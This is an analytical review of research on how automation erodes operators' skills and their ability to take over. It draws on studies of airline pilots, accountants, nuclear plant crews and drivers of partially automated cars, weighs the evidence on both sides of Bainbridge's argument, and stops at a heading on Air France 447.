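Hardly anyone who rides in a lift could operate one by hand, but this does not matter because a safety brake stops a falling lift automatically. By the same reasoning, deskilling is harmful only if someone will need the lost skill. If a machine does a job better than a person, its designers should focus on making it stop or recover by itself rather than rely on an unpractised person to rescue it.

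Norman makes this case for cars. He says he is a fan of fully automated cars and regards them as the cure for road accidents, but he thinks the danger comes from partial automation. When an airliner's automation fails at cruising altitude, its pilots usually have minutes to respond, and many train in simulators every six months. A driver has one or two seconds, and a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 180 feet in two seconds. The driver may also have had no training since passing the driving test.

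In 2013 the US road-safety regulator defined a level of automation at which the car drives itself for the whole trip and nobody needs to be available to take over. One level below, the person must be ready to take control after a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Norman favors the higher level as the goal, but he warns that the last few percent of driving situations are the hardest to automate. Until cars can handle them, he wants the driver to stay involved. He expects partial automation to make crashes fewer but larger, with many vehicles involved. He offered no data for this prediction, but it can be tested against accident records.

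In the earlier example, there are two upsets a year and out-of-practice operators mishandle 10% of them, which causes an average of one accident every five years. An automatic shutdown that fails in 5% of upsets would cut this to one every ten years. The same shutdown would do worse than operators who mishandle only 1% of upsets, so the case for replacing operators is stronger once their skills have faded.

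The plant could also keep its operators as a backup to the automatic shutdown. If the two fail independently, both will fail in 0.5% of upsets, which means one accident in a century. But if operators can also cancel the shutdown, and they wrongly cancel a working one 5% of the time, the plant is back to about one accident every ten years. So operators can be worth keeping even when the machine is better, if they rarely override it when it is right.

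Bainbridge accepted part of this case, since she wanted machines to handle failures that develop within seconds. But she thought substantial human involvement would always remain, because some tasks are not worth the cost of automating and the public would not accept high-risk systems without a person. She also pointed out that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. A machine without an operator depends entirely on its designers having foreseen what could go wrong. Norman himself held in 1989 that operators would be unnecessary only if the equipment never failed and could handle every situation.

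The argument is harder to apply in medicine, because often there is no safe way to stop. A driverless car that cannot interpret the road may be able to pull over. Software that cannot interpret a head scan has to refer it to somebody, since the patient may be bleeding. If the hospital's doctors can no longer read such scans without help, referring the scan to them is not safe. The hospital would need either software that can also handle the rare scans or some doctors who keep practising reading scans unaided.

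### The questions that divide the four views

Bainbridge and the people who answered her disagree about six questions that evidence can help to settle:

- *Do skills fade when a machine takes over the work?* If they fade badly, Bainbridge is right about one of her main premises, and better feedback alone will not be enough. If experienced operators keep their skills for years, much of her argument fails. Supporters of full automation can accept either answer, as long as nobody will need the skill.
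- *Can a person who has been monitoring take over?* Success with better displays would favour Norman and Endsley. Jamieson and Skraaning would gain support if trained crews took over equally well at every degree of automation, including when the automation itself failed. If even well-trained people with good displays respond too late, that favours Bainbridge, and where seconds count it also favours removing the person as the fallback.
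- *Do accident records bear out the fear?* A fall in the total number of accidents would not settle this, because Bainbridge's argument allows for one. Accidents in which capable crews failed to take over from reliable machines would support her. A better record for vehicles with no human fallback than for those that rely on one would support full automation, if both drive in similar conditions.
- *Are advisers different?* If making the final decision preserves people's unaided performance, designers have good reason to automate the analysis and leave the decision to a person. If their performance declines anyway, Bainbridge was right that following advice gives people too little practice in thinking for themselves.
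- *Can practice repair the loss?* Bainbridge's remedies depend on it. If a few hours in a simulator restore most of what operators have lost, keeping them as a fallback is affordable. If practice has to be so frequent that no employer will pay for it, the case for removing them becomes stronger.
- *How much may a safety case claim for the operator?* The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* asks whether research supports the assumption that an average driver can stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving. If tests show that a particular crew with a particular display usually succeeds, designers can claim some safety credit for them, as Norman or Jamieson and Skraaning might hope. If operators do much worse than designers assume, Bainbridge's warning applies, and the machine has to provide most of the protection itself.

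## Whether operators lose the skills that automation takes over

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments in a simulator and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees had forgotten enough of the procedures, such as which steps to carry out and in what order, to matter in operation. Their control of the aircraft had also slipped on some measures, but too little to matter. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a broader set of skills that faded, including picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

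Manual control lasts only if people have learned it well. MITRE (2021), in a review of research on skill retention, describes an experiment in which 465 male undergraduates practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. More practice led to better tracking, but the difference between the groups had disappeared after two years without practice. Eight hours is far less than an airline pilot's training, so this result applies more to beginners than to experts.

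Airline pilots also stay in the cockpit while the automation works. They are supposed to follow what it does, for example by checking a new course against the chart, and many airlines let them switch it off now and then to practise. Either one might preserve their skills, so four months of complete inactivity may be a poor guide to how automation affects those skills.

### Sixteen airline pilots flying by hand

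Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. They had spent about three-quarters of their careers in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next.

The pilots flew with three degrees of automation:

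- *Autopilot:* the machine flew the aircraft and controlled its speed.
- *Manual control with guidance:* the pilot moved the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. An automatic throttle managed the engines.
- *Raw instruments:* the pilot flew without the autopilot or flight director, and worked out the steering and thrust from the basic instruments.

All 16 pilots said they had practised flying on raw instruments a lot when they first trained. Only two still did so at least sometimes, although 11 sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

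The table shows how many assigned speeds, altitudes and courses the pilots missed. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, which involves a busy few minutes. To save time, the researchers tested the autopilot only during the arrival.

| Phase and error | Autopilot | Manual with guidance | Raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed off by more than 10 knots | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
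| Arrival: altitude off by more than 300 feet | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Arrival: off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Approach: speed off by more than 10 knots | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach: speed off by more than 10 knots | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

During the arrival and approach, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. A few pilots on raw instruments strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway, but they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Casner and colleagues conclude that these skills were mostly intact.

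The speed errors during the missed approach fit this conclusion less well, and the paper's table and text contradict each other about them. The table lists the 12 errors under raw instruments, as does the copy that Werfelman (2015) printed in *Use It or Lose It* for the Flight Safety Foundation. In the text, however, Casner and colleagues write that pilots made more errors when they had the flight director. The reported odds ratio of 9.0 doesn't show which version is correct, because it is 12/20 divided by 2/30 whichever condition produced the 12 errors.

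The table is probably right. Casner and colleagues suggest that the missed approach overwhelmed the pilots' ability to scan their instruments, and they recommend more practice on raw instruments. They would be unlikely to recommend this if pilots had done better on raw instruments. If the table is right, pilots on raw instruments missed more than a third of their assigned speeds in the most demanding phase. Their manual skill was good enough for routine flying but much less reliable under pressure.

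### Keeping track and finding faults

The same pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used older equipment that tunes in to radio beacons, and they had to follow the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each point along the route. All 16 had trained on it extensively, but none still practised with it without the computer's course for reference.

Operating the equipment gave them little trouble. Only one pilot failed to tune a beacon correctly, one had difficulty flying to it, and nobody missed an assigned speed. They made more errors when they had to work out where they were and what came next:

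- Four pilots did not start a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Between them they missed five of the 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four failed to set the final approach course.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway.
- Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

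Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without any of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also created three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that normally warns pilots about them. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. These are the numbers of pilots, out of 16, who took each step:

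| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Suffered the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not check a second instrument that would have shown what was wrong. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter drifted off their altitude.

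Diagnosis often came too late as well. Thirteen pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault and 12 left their altitude, so at least nine did both. At least 14 pilots diagnosed the airspeed fault but still came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others four to 13 times. After the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

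Seven of the 16 pilots said their airlines' regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers a few familiar faults and does not teach pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one.

None of this directly measures a loss. The researchers tested each pilot once, so they cannot show how well the same person navigated 20 years earlier, and they had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation. Perhaps navigation and fault-finding are harder than steering, and these pilots were never much better at them. This possibility is a serious concern for the instrument faults, because losing every airspeed reading would trouble almost any crew. The evidence of a real loss is stronger for navigation, which all the pilots had once learned thoroughly and none now practised. Mengelkoch's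 experiment also supports a real loss, because it tested the same people before and after a gap and found the same difference between control and procedure.

Casner and colleagues suggest that navigation suffered because pilots whose minds wandered more had fallen out of the habit of following the computer's progress. Roughly every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. In the hand-flying tests, pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% with manual control and guidance, and 6.9% on raw instruments. Mind-wandering did not predict how well pilots steered, but those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). If the researchers are right, a pilot could keep the skill of navigating by paying attention while the computer works.

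The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who daydream may also make more mistakes during a test even if they have lost no skill.

### Recent practice and precise control

Other researchers have found a greater decline in pilots' manual skills. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. On all five, they performed below the standard for a US airline transport licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled.

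The definition of an error helps reconcile the two results. By Casner's standard, a pilot could stray 250 feet from an assigned altitude without making an error. A test with such wide limits shows whether a pilot can still fly the aircraft safely, but it can miss a decline in how well the pilot flies, which narrower limits would detect.

Ebbatson measured this finer kind of skill in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; results also published with colleagues as a journal article in 2010). He had 66 pilots fly a crosswind approach and then abandon the landing in a Boeing 737 simulator, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. None had failed the regular proficiency check just before, yet examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the standard the airline wanted.

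The number of approaches that a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted performance on some measures, while total flying hours predicted it on none. Pilots with more recent practice held a steadier airspeed during the approach, with a correlation of –0.436 between practice and variation in speed. Practice therefore accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their airspeed. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of his weaker correlations are probably due to chance, but this was the strongest correlation he found with recent practice.

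Steady airspeed matters because an aircraft that gets too slow near the ground has little room to recover. Ebbatson describes a pilot who switched off the flight director in an Airbus A321 during a manual approach to East Midlands airport in England. The pilot let the speed fall too far, had to raise the nose sharply to soften the landing, and struck the tail on the runway.

Pilots with more recent practice also made smaller control movements on several measures, but they followed the beams to the runway no more closely than the others. The difference in control movements supports Bainbridge's prediction that an expert's economy of movement would fade. The less practised pilots still followed the beams, though, so they had hardly become beginners.

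Ebbatson's results are correlations, and pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. Those who are good at it may enjoy it and do it more. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared groups whose practice depended mainly on their jobs. Long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while short-haul first officers had made 16.6. Almost none of the pilots were volunteers, because the researchers suspected that skilled pilots are more likely to come forward. (Casner's 16 pilots were all paid volunteers, so they may have been better than average.)

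After a scripted autopilot failure, seven of the 27 captains (25.9%) went outside the limits that pilots must meet for their licences, compared with two of the 30 first officers (6.7%). The captains had over four times as many flight hours, so their greater experience had not kept more of them within the limits.

But the captains were also 20 years older on average, and they flew an A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Any of these differences could have contributed. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separates some of them by testing 126 pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of precision, with long-haul pilots performing worse. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school did. Because long-haul and short-haul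 pilots work in different fleets, practice may not explain the whole gap, but rank and seniority no longer look like good alternative explanations.

Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that precise control depends on practice in recent weeks, but they don't show that pilots without that practice have forgotten how to fly.

### Accountants who lost their software

Evidence from outside the cockpit is scarcer. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe that lost an automated system after seven years. The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose value a company writes down over time. This work is difficult in the firm's country because accounting and tax rules differ, and small mismatches can build up unnoticed for years.

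From 2008, the accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to write down its value. The software then calculated the figures, filled in a form that looked exactly like the tax office's own, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. According to Sue, an experienced accountant, "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants remained responsible for the reports but began to submit them without checking them. One of them, Mary, copied the suggested answers into her replies to the tax office.

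The firm had taken some precautions. It sent one accountant to outside courses and had that person teach the others, and the software could show the reasoning behind its calculations. But the accountants rarely opened these explanations, and another accountant, Amy, recalled that she often stopped listening during the training because the software had already worked everything out.

In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to make the firm's computing more uniform, not realising how much the accountants relied on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They found they no longer knew how to do the work with confidence and had to relearn it on the job. One found checking the figures by hand painstaking, but it also made the process clearer to her.

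Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people and did not measure anyone's skill before or after the software arrived. The accountants' memories may be unreliable, and some of their difficulty may have come from the extra work rather than from forgetting. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so their cases are partly a failure to learn skills rather than a loss of them. Sue's case is a clearer example of deskilling because she had done this work extensively before.

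The case shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden. For seven years the reports were correct and the tax office asked fewer questions than before, so neither the accountants nor their managers had any reason to suspect a problem. They saw how the accountants performed unaided only when the software was removed. The case also weakens the idea that keeping people informed is enough to preserve their knowledge, because the accountants had explanations and regular training but no need to use either.

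### What fades first

Bainbridge treated the loss of manual skill and of knowledge as separate problems, and the evidence supports her more strongly on knowledge. Well-learned manual control lasts better than she implied. It becomes less precise after weeks with little practice, which can be dangerous when an engine has failed or the aircraft is close to the ground, but experienced pilots can usually still fly by hand. The ability to remember procedures, keep track of the situation and diagnose faults seems to fade sooner, though only Mengelkoch's experiment shows this by testing the same people twice.

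Manual skill may fade faster in a power station or chemical plant than in a cockpit, because airline pilots still take the controls for some landings, whereas a plant operator may go months without adjusting a valve. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to pilots who had mastered manual flying. If airlines shorten that training, the next generation may not learn the skill well enough to retain it.

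For many overrides, losing manual skill is a smaller worry than losing the ability to diagnose the problem. The hard part for the reactor operator in the earlier example is deciding whether to believe the alarm or the screen. Pilots face the same kind of problem with a faulty heading indicator, which only nine of Casner's 16 pilots diagnosed.

Suppose she diagnoses the fault she faces as often as those pilots did, about 56% of the time, and each of the other five steps of the override succeeds 95% of the time. Her chance of success falls from 0.74 to 0.44. If her employer then trained her until she never made a mistake with the valve, that chance would rise only to 0.46.

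## Whether a person who has been monitoring can notice a failure and take over

Even an operator who has kept all her skills has to use them at short notice, after the machine has done the work for a long time. She may not notice that the machine has gone wrong, or she may notice in time and then handle the process badly. Automation affects noticing and acting differently. For example, a loud alarm can make a driver look up at once, but he still has to work out which way to steer.

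### Noticing

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search a screen for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key. According to results he published in 1948, they missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

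Bainbridge based her half-hour limit on Mackworth's work, but he found a less drastic decline than her limit suggests. Most of the decline came early, and in the last half-hour the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. The decline largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when Mackworth told them each time whether they had been right. A reliable machine gives its operator almost no such feedback, because it rarely fails.

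Mackworth's volunteers only watched, so his results cannot show whether they would have noticed more if they had been in control. Wickens and Kessel tested this in experiments around 1980. A person either kept a cursor on a moving target with a joystick or watched an autopilot do it. Sometimes the system began to respond differently to the controls, as an aircraft might after damage, and the person had to report the change. People who were steering detected it better. Someone who pushes a stick and gets an unexpected response has evidence that someone watching lacks. Practice in steering also helped people detect failures when they later only watched, which fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

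But people sometimes detect failures better when monitoring than when controlling by hand. Ephrath and Young (1981), whose mixed results Bainbridge cited, concluded that which is better depends on workload. People with one simple thing to control detected failures better when they steered by hand, but pilots in the busier cockpit simulator detected them better with an autopilot.

Controlling a process by hand provides information about it but also uses up attention, which may explain why the results differ. If a reactor operator adjusts one valve herself, she will probably notice that the reactor needs more cooling than usual. If she has to adjust six, she may be too busy to see a fault in any of them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly concludes that the benefit of dividing tasks between people and machines depends on the context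 and on how designers divide them, and that automating whenever it is feasible can do harm.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people monitor automation while doing other work. Volunteers steered a cursor and managed fuel by hand in a simple computer version of a cockpit, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The system caught 87.5% of faults throughout for some volunteers and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

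Volunteers whose machine had constant reliability detected about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose machine varied in reliability. Average reliability was the same for both groups, so the difference was not simply due to the second group having a worse machine. In a further experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults missed by a machine with constant reliability.

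So these people could do the monitoring but gave it too little attention. This is complacency, a different problem from the one Mackworth found. Rest breaks, which might help a tired observer, won't help a busy one who has stopped looking at a gauge because it has always been right.

The reactor controller that held the temperature steady for seven months is like the consistent machine in the experiment, but far more consistent. Even the better version in the experiment missed about two faults every ten minutes, whereas an operator may wait years for a controller to fail, so 33% should not be taken as an estimate for a real plant. The reactor also has an independent alarm, which helps the operator notice a failure, while nothing told the volunteers that the automatic system had missed a fault.

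### Taking control again

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people make decisions after automation fails. People made navigation decisions about car journeys with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. Some versions only made suggestions, while the most automated version made the decision itself. Then the system broke down and people had to decide alone.

People who had used the fully automatic version took longer to make their first decisions after the breakdown. They also understood the situation less well, although they had taken in the basic facts about as well as everyone else. They had apparently looked at the right information without thinking about what it meant. The intermediate versions did less harm, which encouraged the idea that a medium degree of automation is best.

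Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to be conclusive alone. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 of them in the meta-analysis that Wickens and colleagues still cite for the lumberjack effect. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, which Onnasch's team ranked from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked people's results at each degree, treating results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

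To see how closely the two rankings matched, they calculated Kendall's tau (τ). It takes every possible pair of versions and asks whether the more automated one also had the better result:

τ = (pairs where more automation went with a higher score − pairs where it went with a lower score) ÷ all pairs

For example, an experiment with four versions has six pairs. If in five pairs people perform worse after the more automated version breaks down, and in the sixth they perform better, τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. τ ranges from −1, when every increase in automation goes with a lower score, to +1, when every increase goes with a higher one. The formula needs a correction when versions are tied.

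The table shows the average τ for four measures. The last three columns give the number of experiments in which the score rose, showed no clear change, or fell with automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | .509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
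| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The benefit while the machine works is clear, but the harm after a breakdown is much less clear. Only nine experiments measured that harm, and only five found it. Onnasch's team reported p-values of .031 for manual performance and .049 for situation awareness, just under the usual threshold of .05. But they tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted. Testing for an effect in either direction would double the p-values to about .06 and .10, so neither result would be significant. One-directional tests are defensible when researchers predict the direction in advance, as they did here, but the evidence is weaker than readers might assume when they see the results called "significant".

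Ranks also do not show the size of an effect. A half-second delay counts as much as a complete failure to regain control if both are statistically significant. A τ of −.337 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third, and designers cannot use it to calculate how much worse an operator will do.

Another weakness of the situation awareness result is that Onnasch's team counted people as having lost awareness when they followed wrong advice or missed something the machine had failed to flag. These errors may well come from poor awareness, but people can also make them for other reasons, such as deciding that the machine probably knows better. The result therefore combines awareness with the errors that poor awareness is supposed to explain.

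### The boundary between analysis and action

The most practical finding of the meta-analysis was that people tended to perform worse after a breakdown if the machine had helped to select an action than if it had only gathered or analysed information. In the six of the 18 experiments that made this comparison, the average τ for manual performance after a breakdown was −.90, compared with −.337 overall. Onnasch's team proposed that choosing an action keeps people informed about the situation, just as people remember a word better if they come up with it themselves. They advised designers who are seriously concerned about takeovers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

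In hospital diabetes care, the boundary lies between software that predicts a patient's glucose levels and software that recommends a dose, and a nurse can accept a recommended dose without thinking about the patient.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a correlation of −.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Both used students, and Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, helped to run both. The meta-analysis team also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, along with several other factors that made no difference. The boundary is a good hypothesis for other researchers to test.

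The meta-analysis gives less support to the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. Onnasch's team found no degree below which automation can be increased without a drawback, and thought that each increase probably makes a later takeover somewhat harder. If they are right, a designer can choose how much risk to accept but cannot avoid the trade-off by choosing a medium degree.

Almost none of this evidence comes from professionals. Of the four experiments Jamieson and Skraaning singled out that did not use students, only the one with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. One experiment cannot establish that the degree of automation doesn't affect professionals, but it gives no reason to assume that they behave like students.

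### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies, which they describe as steps toward disillusionment with the standard models. The most important was a 2002 experiment with licensed operators in a full-plant simulator. The operators carried out procedures by hand or with one of three versions of a computer system, which did progressively more of the work. According to Wickens and colleagues, the system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief equipment, and the failure was a valve that did not close.

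The degree of automation made no reliable difference to how quickly operators responded, how well they performed or how heavy they found the workload. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, a large effect that accounted for 30% of the relevant variation. The lumberjack effect would have reduced awareness instead. The only support for the lumberjack effect came from the operators themselves, who rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher when the system was more automated.

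An earlier experiment in a French simulator had similar results. Automating the procedures further made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The experiment is weak evidence about trained crews, however. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics are consistent with only six people each trying all three versions.

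In a third study, from 2009, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power by itself, and operators stepped in when something failed. They were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so they seemed likely to fall out of the loop. The researchers looked for moments of unusually poor awareness or performance, and had an expert press a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track of the process. They found 17 probable cases of a crew being out of the loop, and 127 in which the crew seemed to be in it. After experts studied the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

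That conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgement. When a crew does badly, something other than automation can usually explain it, such as a hard scenario or a confusing display, and each such explanation removes a case from the list. This kind of search also doesn't show how the same crews would have done with less automation, but it does show that highly automated control did not leave crews constantly lost.

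The remaining study, from 1998, raises a problem with ranking automation in a complex plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done in each scenario, for example by counting their actions or adding up how long they were active. Different calculations gave different answers and could be used to justify almost any classification. This is a good objection to comparing the degree of automation across different tasks, but it has less force against the procedure experiments, where each version of one system clearly did more than the last.

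### Why the nuclear results differ

The simplest explanation is the objection from Wickens and colleagues that the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. More help from a working system may well improve the way a crew handles a broken valve. Similarly, if a road is closed while drivers still have satellite navigation, those with the best navigation will probably find the detour fastest, but this doesn't show how they would manage without it.

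Jamieson and Skraaning's classification of the experiment adds to this doubt. In 2018 they listed its performance result under routine work and left the column for a return to manual work blank, but in their later article about the experiment they reported that it had no measure of routine performance. A broken valve in a plant with a working procedure system does not fit easily into either routine work or a return to manual work, so the experiment cannot cleanly test a trade-off between the two.

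Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which of the plant's readings were important at a given moment, and someone who knows the plant well in general might answer correctly without knowing the current values. For example, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the measure responded to changes in the scenario and worked well in another experiment, on teamwork. This shows that the measure can detect differences, but not that those differences are in the kind of awareness a takeover requires.

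A further objection is that there were only eight crews. If automation made crews worse by half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two versions across eight crews would detect it less than one time in four. Finding no difference in speed or performance is therefore weak evidence that none exists. However, the small number of crews cannot easily explain why awareness went up, so a challenge to that result has to rest on the objection to the measure.

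Finally, Wickens and colleagues think the operators' ratings deserved more weight, because the questions behind them were most directly about being out of the loop. Operators may misjudge their own performance, like the pilots who overestimated their flying skills. But if trained operators feel less in touch with the plant at higher degrees of automation, that is at least a reason to run the test in which the system itself fails.

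In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning corrected what they saw as a misrepresentation, answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Some other nuclear research disagrees with them. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern while the machine works, though lower awareness does not by itself mean that a takeover would fail.

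*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept of awareness against critics by citing Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies. Objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used them, with an average correlation of .46. Awareness would then account for about a fifth of the variation in performance. That is enough to take a loss of awareness seriously, but an awareness score is not a substitute for watching a crew take over.

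There is fairly good evidence that more automation makes people worse at taking over in simple tasks that students learn in a few hours. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the effect for licensed crews, and it could be close to zero. To measure it, researchers would have to give trained crews several versions of the same system, let them rely on it for a long time, and then make the system itself fail without warning.

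### Where drivers look

Driving studies provide much more evidence, partly because drivers are easier to recruit than nuclear operators. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. All the studies compared manual driving with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road.

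Drivers looked at the road less when the automation was on, and more at the instrument panel and at things outside the driving task. The overall difference was about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. It did not differ reliably between simulator and real-road studies, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. These results are much stronger evidence of a change in attention than anything from the nuclear simulators.

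The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as using a phone, is less consistent. The increase was large in three simulator samples, but small and not statistically significant in seven samples from real roads. There were also signs of publication bias. Some of the road studies found more phone use in particular circumstances, such as later in a drive. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for something to do, which would also fit Casner's finding that pilots' minds wandered most when they were using the autopilot.

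Vasta and Biondi reviewed only cars that require constant supervision, and found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it by hand. Supervising a car may be about as demanding as driving it, at least for someone who does it properly. In an earlier review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 when driving by hand and at 22.7 with highly automated driving. That review included cars that do not require constant supervision, which may explain the difference.

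De Winter and colleagues also found that drivers in highly automated cars completed 261% as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers did. Automation frees attention, which drivers can give to the road or to something else. Their situation awareness could be better than in manual driving when they had instructions or a reason to look for objects around them, but it was worse when they did something unrelated to driving. Similarly, the volunteers in the 1993 gauge experiment monitored well when they had no other work.

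An attentive supervisor may see more than a busy driver, which undermines the strongest version of Bainbridge's claim about monitoring. But it is hard to keep a supervisor attentive after hundreds of uneventful trips. An experimenter's instructions may keep someone attentive for an hour in a simulator, but that is poor evidence that an owner's manual will do so for years.

### How long a takeover takes

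Most takeover experiments warn drivers and measure the time until they brake, steer or switch the automation off. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 such studies and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Ordinary drivers would therefore probably take longer than the average, because their first real takeover may come after months of automated driving.

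Average response times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some drivers were probably slow because they saw no need to hurry, so they would not necessarily take as long in an emergency. But a designer who allows three seconds because that is the average gives too little time to roughly half the drivers, depending on the shape of the distribution.

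Touching the controls is also only the start of a takeover. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers of an obstacle either five or seven seconds before they would reach it. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. In an experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable again. A study that measures only the time until the driver grips the wheel would count all these drivers as having taken over.

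A longer warning is useful only if the car can predict the problem. To give seven seconds' notice at 60 miles an hour, it has to identify the problem from more than 600 feet away. It may be able to do this for the end of a mapped motorway, but not for an obstacle its sensors have failed to detect.

In that case the driver gets no warning and has to notice the failure before he can respond. Under the US road-safety regulator's guidelines, a single glance away from the road of more than two seconds counts as distracting. If a driver looks away for two seconds just as the car fails, and then takes the average of nearly three seconds to respond, the car will travel about 400 feet before he does anything.

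## What accidents and safety records show

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators cannot assign crews to different levels of automation. But many of the people they study are trained professionals who had long relied on a machine and then had to take over without warning. Few experiments have tested people in that situation.

### Air France 447

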